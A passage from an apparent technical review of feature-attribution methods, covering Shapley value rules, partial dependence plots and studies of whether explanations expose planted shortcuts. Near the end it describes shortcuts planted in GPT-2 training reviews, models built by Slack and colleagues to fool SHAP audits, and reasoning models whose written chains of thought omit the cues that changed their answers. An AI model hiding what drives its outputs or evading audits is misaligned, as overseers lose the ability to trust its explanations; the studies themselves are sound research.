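Later work has mostly studied how simple a model must be for a score to be useful. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a method is complete and linear and gives unused features a score of 0, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, the model's maximum curvature limits the remainder. In the table above, the gradient term is −1 for both $t(1-t)$ and $3t - 2t^2$. The remainder is 1 for the first, which cancels the gradient term, and 2 for the second, which makes the score positive. For a linear model the remainder is 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity for their own framework.

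*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who knows what class of functions a model belongs to and sees one prediction, then an explanation of it. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other points that was possible before. The paper finds that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when depth is capped. SHAP remains uninformative even for sums of one-feature functions, where it recovers each part exactly, if the parts can be arbitrarily deep trees.

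The reason resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' construction. SHAP values at a point depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with it. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample without changing that average or those outputs. Gradients fail similarly when slopes can change arbitrarily fast, and they become informative when both the slopes and how fast they change are limited. The bar for "informative" is very low, since an explanation passes if it constrains the model in a tiny region around the input, so the negative results matter more than the positive ones.

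*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for a network's features with the effects of intervening on those features, and found mixed results. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate components. Most of the apparent links between scores and effects disappeared after statistical correction. SHAP performed well above chance at locating sentiment cues that the researchers had inserted, but it failed to locate deletions. Agreement between attribution methods also did not indicate agreement with the causal effects, so a user cannot validate one method's heat map by comparing it with another's.

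If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same across retraining, and put every feature in order. They give the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. In a survey of 77 public data sets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting any ties. Each single-model ranking may still be accurate for the model it describes, but the lender would be wrong to treat it as a fact about borrowers.

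## Correlated inputs and the choice of what to average over

A Shapley value depends on the values substituted for absent features. For example, a mortality model that takes age and waist measurement as inputs needs a number for both, even when one is treated as absent. When features are correlated, the choice of substitutes can completely change the explanation.

Two rules for choosing them dominate. Let $S$ be the set of features that keep their actual values $x_S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be the rest. The conditional rule averages over values of the rest that fit the known features:

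$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal rule ignores that dependence:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Suppose the patient is 70 and only age is in $S$. The conditional rule averages the model's output over the 70-year-olds in the data. The marginal rule sets everyone's age to 70, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the output over the whole dataset.

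The two rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but usually different scores otherwise. Both are called SHAP, which still causes confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their software approximated it with the marginal rule, which was easier to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal one.

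### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are binary and always equal, so the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half the time. The model ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the two rules give these average outputs:

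| Features kept | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only in the third row. Under the conditional rule, keeping $x_2 = 1$ restricts the average to cases where $x_1$ is also 1, so the output is 1. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ is still 0 half the time.

The conditional rule gives $x_2$ an average of ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4 over the two orders, and it also gives 1/4 to $x_1$. The marginal rule gives 0 to $x_2$, which adds nothing in either order, and 1/2 to $x_1$.

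This is consistent with the axiom that a player who never contributes gets nothing. The axiom applies to the game, whose payoffs are the numbers in the table. In the conditional game $x_2$ does contribute, since learning its value raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The axiom does not guarantee zero credit for a feature that the model ignores.

Weaker correlations have the same effect on a smaller scale. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

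$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Bigr) + \frac{\rho\beta_2 x_1}{2}$$

The marginal score is $\beta_1 x_1$. If the model ignores the first feature, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the conditional score is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1 / 2$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta_2 = x_1 = 1$, the unused feature gets a conditional score of 0.4.

Real data sets give the same result. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) examines a linear model for predicting diabetes that ignores seven of the ten available variables. Shapley values computed from a fixed baseline give those seven a score of zero, but conditional values do not. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They left out body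 mass index. The marginal rule gave it a score of zero, but the conditional rule shifted credit to it from features the model used.

The conditional scores therefore depend on which features an analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. This matters for the hospital tokens on chest films, because Zech and colleagues found that many regions of a film identify the hospital. Suppose a model uses only the token, and each of 35 other regions is enough to determine exactly which kind of token the film has. The conditional rule then gives the token 1/36 of the credit and divides the other 35/36 among regions the model does not use.

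### Typing a value into the age field

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule was right and that SHAP's software had unintentionally improved on its theory. They distinguish a real person's features from the inputs given to the program. Normally the two match, so a 70-year-old's record has 70 in the age field. But anyone with access to the program can change that entry to 40, and the patient's real age stays the same.

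Typing a value is an intervention on the input. It cuts the field's link to the patient's real age, and with it the link to everything that correlates with age. The other fields keep the joint distribution they have in the data. The average output is then

$$E\bigl[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is the marginal rule. The conditional rule instead gives $E[\hat Y \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average output among cases that happen to have these values. The same difference separated observing a tag on a chest film from putting one there. The derivation needs no causal graph of the world, because its only causal assumption is that a program's inputs produce its output.

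Their experiments add less than their argument does. In one, they drew four features at random from a set of 10,299 smartphone motion recordings, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined each feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the marginal scores came closer to it. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison favored the marginal scores by construction.

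Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional rule unsound. In the example above, if $x_1$ caused $x_2$ and received all the credit, the scores would be 1/2 and 0. If $x_2$ caused $x_1$ and received the credit instead, they would be 0 and 1/2. With two features, the conditional rule averages the scores from these two cases, whatever the real causal relation is, and Rozenfeld objects that this treats correlation as causation. The objection is decisive against anyone who reads the scores as effects. It has less force against the rule's defenders, who read them as a measure of how informative each feature is about the output.

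### Inputs that never occur

The marginal rule has a serious problem too. It shows that $f$ ignores $x_2$ only by running the model on (0, 1), an input that never appears in the data.

A second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every real case. The marginal rule scores $f$ as (1/2, 0) and $g$ as (0, 1/2), which are opposite explanations of identical predictions. The conditional rule gives both models (1/4, 1/4). Nothing in the training data favours $f$ over $g$, so chance in training could determine which one a developer gets.

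Impossible inputs are common in practice. Rozenfeld mentions a child under 16 with a driver's licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two, so almost any substitution violates that relationship. A model isn't trained to give sensible outputs on such inputs, but the marginal rule averages those outputs into the score. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on all real data and still get very different scores from it.

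Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make the fullest case for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a neural network on American census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

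If the other features determine sex exactly, a developer can replace the sex input with a formula that computes it from them, without changing any prediction. The sex field's marginal score is then zero, which is correct in that the model no longer uses it. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from this score that the model treats women and men alike.

Deliberate deception can also make the marginal score wrong about the field. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* notes that such a model can rely only on race for real people while race still receives a score of zero.

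Frye and colleagues also tested the rules on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and each feature was a noisy reading of that value. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were instead noisy readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these points with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the first five features. The marginal rule got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. The marginal rule failed because it mixes features from points with different hidden values, which creates new outliers.

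This is strong evidence for outlier detection, where the task is entirely about the correlations. It is also the easiest case for the conditional rule, because Frye and colleagues wrote the distribution themselves and could sample from it directly. With real data, analysts have to estimate the distribution. Each subset of features has its own conditional distribution, so 20 features have more than a million, and errors in the estimates become errors in the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large models pretrained on tables for this estimation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two current packages that estimate conditional scores do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

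Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22". The conditional rule requires a second model of how the features are related, and the marginal rule depends on how the model being explained behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that each rule is right for a different purpose. An explanation that is true to the model should give no credit to features the model doesn't use, while one that is true to the data should share credit among features that carry the same information. Scott Lundberg, who had proposed SHAP, was a co-author.

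Their example of the first purpose is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking from the top, they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. Some features ranked high in the conditional ranking because of their correlations with other features, and changing them had little effect on the output.

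The marginal rule was almost certain to do best in this experiment because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal score. The experiment illustrates what the score means, but it does not show that applicants would benefit, because paying off a debt also changes other entries on the form, which the experiment held fixed.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value under both the marginal and the conditional rule. Both rankings beat chance, and the conditional one recovered more of the 40 genes. A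 Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops a causal gene, the marginal rule gives that gene no credit, while the conditional rule gives it a share because it is correlated with the gene that was kept.

They also found a faster way to share credit among correlated features. An Elastic Net, which adds a second penalty that spreads weight across those features, did about as well with the marginal rule. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

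A result from Frye and colleagues helps explain what "true to the data" means. If a model has learned the outcome's probabilities perfectly, the conditional value of a set of features is $P(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given those features alone, which doesn't depend on the model. They tested this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features. They retrained a forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

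Conditional scores describe which features predict the outcome, but those features may not cause it. For example, the conditional rule would credit a hospital token because it predicts pneumonia. The gene experiment avoided this problem by design, because all the causes were among the measured genes and the simulated response had no effect on any of them. In a real laboratory, the ranking would be a list of candidates to test in experiments.

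For models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. That seems sensible if the aim is to explain the model, but the choice may not affect what people do with the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None made the reviewers more accurate than having no explanation, though explanations made them more confident.

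### Partial dependence plots

The height of a partial dependence plot at $x_j$ is the model's average output with feature $j$ set to that value:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) = E\bigl[f(x_j, X_{\bar j})\bigr]$$

where $X_{\bar j}$ stands for all the other features. This is the marginal rule with only feature $j$ kept. In the two-feature example, the plot for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and the plot for $x_2$ is flat at 1/2. The plot shares the marginal rule's weakness too, since the flat line comes from running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0).

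Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, with the model's output in place of the average outcome. If the model has learned $E[Y \mid X = x]$ accurately and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, the plot shows $E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)]$, the feature's effect in the world. The criterion requires that none of the other features is an effect of $X_j$ and that together they block every path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_j$.

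In the hospital example, the plot for the tag depends on which other features the model receives. If the tag is the only input, the plot climbs from 2.5% to 26.7%. A model that also receives the hospital and learns the true rates has a flat plot at 10.3%, the rate under intervention, which correctly shows that the tag has no effect on pneumonia.

Zhao and Hastie apply the causal interpretation to data on 506 areas around Boston, with air pollution as the feature and house prices as the outcome. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features block all back-door paths. Under these assumptions, plots from three models suggest that pollution barely affects prices up to a nitric oxide level of about 0.67 and lowers prices above that level. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes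 from an unrecorded confounder.

Distance from the city's employment centres fails the criterion because it probably affects other features, including crime. House prices rise with distance in the raw data but fall with distance in the plot. Zhao and Hastie interpret this to mean that people pay more to live near work when everything else is equal, but that other features also differ near the centre. The plot holds those features fixed, so it misses any effect that distance has on prices through them.

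*Causal Dependence Plots* proves that a partial dependence plot shows this direct effect on the model's output. In its example, parental income $P$ affects school funding, $F = 2P^3$, and both affect a graduate's salary, $S = F - P^2$, with noise in each equation. Raising $P$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the salary by 0.75 directly and raises it by 1.75 through funding, for a total gain of 1. The partial dependence plot of a perfect model would show only the direct loss of 0.75.

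A random forest trained on these data did even worse. Its plot showed salary rising with income when funding was held fixed, the reverse of the true direct effect. Income and funding are so closely correlated in the data that the forest probably had too few examples of one changing without the other. Even a correct adjustment formula can therefore give the wrong effect if the model it is applied to is wrong.

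Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a non-zero effect on a model's output marks a real cause. They study the average change in the output when a yes-or-no feature goes from 0 to 1, which is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot. They prove that the change is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four things hold:

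- The model gives the outcome's probabilities exactly.
- The data set includes every relevant variable.
- The independences in the data match the causal graph, so that no effects cancel out by coincidence.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

A chest tube in an X-ray of a collapsed lung violates the last condition. If some causes are missing from the data, features that stand in for them, and some with no causal role, can also appear to have an effect. Cheng and colleagues consider their conditions easier to check than a full causal graph, because an analyst only needs to know which features come before the outcome. But that advantage disappears if nobody knows whether an important cause is missing, as is usually the case with hospital records.

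### The errors each rule risks

The conditional rule is prone to false attribution because it credits any feature that correlates with one the model uses. It can also obscure the model's reliance on a feature by dividing the credit among correlated features. A token with 1/36 of the credit would be faint on a heat map, even if it were the only token the model used.

With the marginal rule, the greater danger is missed reliance, because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can hide what it does on real ones. The rule can also produce false attributions. For example, the model $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$, applied to the two features that are always equal, outputs 0 for every real case. But at (1, 1) the marginal rule scores the features 1/4 and −1/4, entirely because of an input that never occurs. However, the rule always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores everywhere.

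Readers can mistake scores from either rule for causal effects. Conditional scores are more tempting to misread this way because, for an accurate model, they do describe the world, though only what predicts what. Marginal scores are often called "interventional", and a doctor who sees that word beside a patient's blood pressure could easily think it refers to an intervention on the patient rather than on the model's input.

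## Whether explanations reveal planted shortcuts

Examples of missed reliance and false attribution are easy to construct with two features. To find out how often these errors occur with trained networks, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network has learned it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. The first demonstrations suggested that explanations would be good at revealing planted shortcuts.

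### Wolves, snow and a clever horse

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

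The other famous success, named after the horse Clever Hans, came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly. Many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag, which they noticed in heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the classifier to Hans, who seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him, but he failed when Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answers, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits with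 explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered such failures in accurate models.

The copyright tag is better evidence than the wolves that a heat map can expose an unsuspected shortcut, because nobody had planted the tag. But we cannot tell from successes alone how many shortcuts the heat maps missed, or whether the map would have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

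Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set out to measure both errors. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis shortly before a hospital deploys it. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs, and they ask whether she could find this out from explanations.

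The team used three tasks: estimating a child's bone-age group from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a small tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand radiographs, for example, they added the tag to images from the pre-puberty group.

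To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they computed a "spurious score". Take images without the signal that the network does not assign to the planted class $j$, add the signal, and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

This is an intervention on the input, much like swapping the markers on a chest film. The team called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures reliance similarly for current models that take both images and text, but it also subtracts the error under a matched edit that does not mislead. Without that control, damage from the edit itself could look like reliance on the cue.

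With both kinds of network in hand, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known signal:** a spurious network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
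- **Unknown signal:** a spurious network's map of an image without the signal, against a normal network's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a normal network's map of an image with the signal, against a spurious network's map of it. A high value is bad.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** a normal network's map of an image with the signal, against the map that highlights only the signal. A high value is bad here too.

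Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values as it propagates gradients back through the network.

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
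| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A user who knows about the tag will usually see it highlighted when looking at a film that has one. The stripes gave similar results. Even a user who knows about the blur will not usually see it highlighted, and no method scored above 0.35 on it in any of the three tasks.

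The false alarms are worse than they look in this table. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.76 against the ideal map for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it. Anyone who took a highlighted tag as proof of reliance would have wrongly concluded that the first group relied on it too.

The unknown-signal figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, but three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their own scale. So the two networks' maps of untagged films differed. This would not help the engineer much, because she has no second network to compare hers with. The maps of two normal networks trained from different random seeds might also differ just as much.

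### Why clean films hide the tag, and why an ignored tag lights up

An attribution explains one output for one input. Suppose a network assigns every tagged film to the pre-puberty group and classifies all other films by the bones. On an untagged film, a map that highlights the bones is correct but reveals nothing about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to pick images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the map for the class associated with it. Both steps require the user to already suspect the signal. If 1% of films carry the tag, an engineer who inspects 50 films at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none that do.

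A saliency map can highlight a tag that the network ignores because the tag is bright and has sharp edges. The early layers of an image network respond to edges wherever they occur, and gradient methods carry traces of that response back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients, with its black baseline, also favours white letters on a dark corner. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps from methods like Guided Backprop hardly depend on the network's later layers, which form much of the decision.

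Some of these false alarms may be partly right, because a spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but it could still shift the probabilities. This does little to defend the maps, though, when those from the two kinds of network match the ideal about equally well.

Other kinds of explanation also depended on guessing the shortcut well. TCAV, which scores concepts, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team supplied those as concepts, but it missed the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the team supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the spurious network's scores were not statistically distinguishable from the normal network's. ACE tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segments isolated the tag in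 only 25% of examples.

The team also tried influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. For a tagged test film, a spurious network's top-ranked images contained more tagged films, so a user who had already chosen a tagged film might notice the pattern. But researchers often judge such a ranking by how many of the top images share the test image's class, and that measure improved when the network relied on a shortcut, which would have reassured the engineer.

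### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These were the median ratings:

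| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among users who received no warning, each kind of explanation lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale and does not count as rejection. Only users who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

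The paper concludes that none of the methods works without a warning. The median ratings slightly favor SmoothGrad and TCAV, whose users rated the normal model one point above the spurious one, while users with no explanation rated both models 4. Users shown influence functions rated both models 3, so the explanations made them more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart. A warning alone didn't help either, since warned users who saw only the predictions preferred the spurious model.

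Two other user studies also raise concerns about explanations that carry little useful information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 online participants that again used wolves and huskies to test bias detection. People who received uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who received none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a study in which 83 participants received explanations of a model that discriminated by race and gender, with varying amounts of extra material, such as accuracy statistics. The extra material led to support that the model did not deserve.

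### Replacing the reader, and choosing the films

People may fail to find a shortcut in an explanation because the explanation has no trace of it, or because they cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the user with a trained classifier. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, all on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then predicted which kind of network each explanation from the remaining 60 came from. Its accuracy is the explanation method's score, and guessing would give 0.5.

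Every method scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. With a small square planted in a data set of flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.80, influential examples 0.89 and extracted concepts 0.72. Scores stayed above 0.5 even on images without the square, from classes unrelated to it, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 and influential examples 0.86. On a data set of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the spurious networks from their heat maps every time, although people see nothing obvious in those maps.

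So explanations of clean images can contain information about a shortcut. The study's title describes such correlations as "unknown", but that seems too strong, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on the same artefact it was trained to detect. An engineer with a single network and no labelled examples is in a much weaker position, as Adebayo and colleagues had assumed.

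Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They built a perfect heat-map method and one that produced pure noise. On the known-signal comparison, the first scored 1.000 and the second 0.965, so the measure barely separates them and is not much use. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images, so the problem may depend on how each team scaled its maps.

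In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) also tested heat maps, using networks trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest films. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive cases. They tested the maps only on films where adding the artefact reversed the prediction, so the network was certainly relying on it in each one. Their main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that fell among the map's 10% most highlighted pixels. Unlike the comparison with an ideal map, this measure does not penalise a map for highlighting the heart as well.

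Under these conditions, a version of SHAP that scores patches instead of single pixels did very well on the tag. It struggled with the bright lines, which are less likely to fit inside a few patches. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP can reliably identify faulty behaviour. This holds for a signal like their tag, provided someone has already chosen films that contain it and knows where to look.

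Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, had the best balance. It bases its prediction on a map for each disease. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), also shows a typical map for each disease as a whole. After the classifier was trained on films with a planted tag, the typical map for an enlarged heart displayed the text "CXR-ROOM1", so a user could have noticed the tag without first picking a tagged film. This helps with unknown shortcuts, but only if the user is prepared to replace the black box.

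### The watermark again

The original Clever Hans study had no control in which the classifier ignored the tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added one in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs under three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same watermark pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

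Clark and colleagues then made heat maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, deconvolution, and two variants of LRP. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three conditions, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had served as a cue or as noise in training explained only 2% to 3%.

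An edge-detection filter that does not use the network produced similar maps. The team also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had the larger numbers. This did not change the picture, but for three of the five methods it mostly turned a watermark's extra importance into a deficit.

The highlighted watermark had some effect even on the networks that had never seen one in training. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the test images carried it. The planted shortcut was also weaker than the ones Adebayo and colleagues used, and a stronger one might have stood out more. Still, these maps could not distinguish a learned shortcut from a visible mark, so a highlighted copyright tag is much weaker evidence of a learned shortcut than it seemed in 2019.

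Two other recent tests found scores that do follow what a network has learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained 17 networks on a three-class data set, each with a coloured patch on a different share of the dog pictures, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, more of the most highlighted pixels in pictures of ships with the patch added lay inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts by hiding them. As a planted block of colour became more common, the scores of real concepts fell together with the network's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. Falling scores for real concepts could warn a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is. But both tests compare networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees, and an auditor normally has only one network.

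### Names in film reviews

Text allows a test without this kind of salience, because words have no edges or brightness. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews, so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, inserting the name linked to negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the name linked to the opposite sentiment. A shortcut can therefore do great damage even when it is so rare that somebody reading explanations at random would hardly ever see it.

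To test the explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the importance scores of the "bad" actor's name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated them better than Integrated Gradients, as did a new method that uses the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. This fits the results on images, where a patch-based SHAP did well and methods that work back from the output through the network did badly. Methods that remove whole words or patches have so far worked better for checking a suspected shortcut. However, the researchers looked only at the scores of names, so their test covers only known signals.

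### Models that write their own explanations

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of vision-language models to answer questions about images, such as how many red squares lie to the left of a blue circle. One model in each pair had to learn the spatial relation. The other was trained only on grids where every red square was to the left of the circle, so it could count red squares and ignore the circle. Accurate explanations should show that the two models reason differently, but widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish them. A heat map highlighting the red squares would fit either model, since both need to find those squares.

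These models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users read it for the same purpose as a post hoc explanation from a separate method. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added misleading cues, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the cue in cases where it had changed the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cue far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even the models trained this way mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text.

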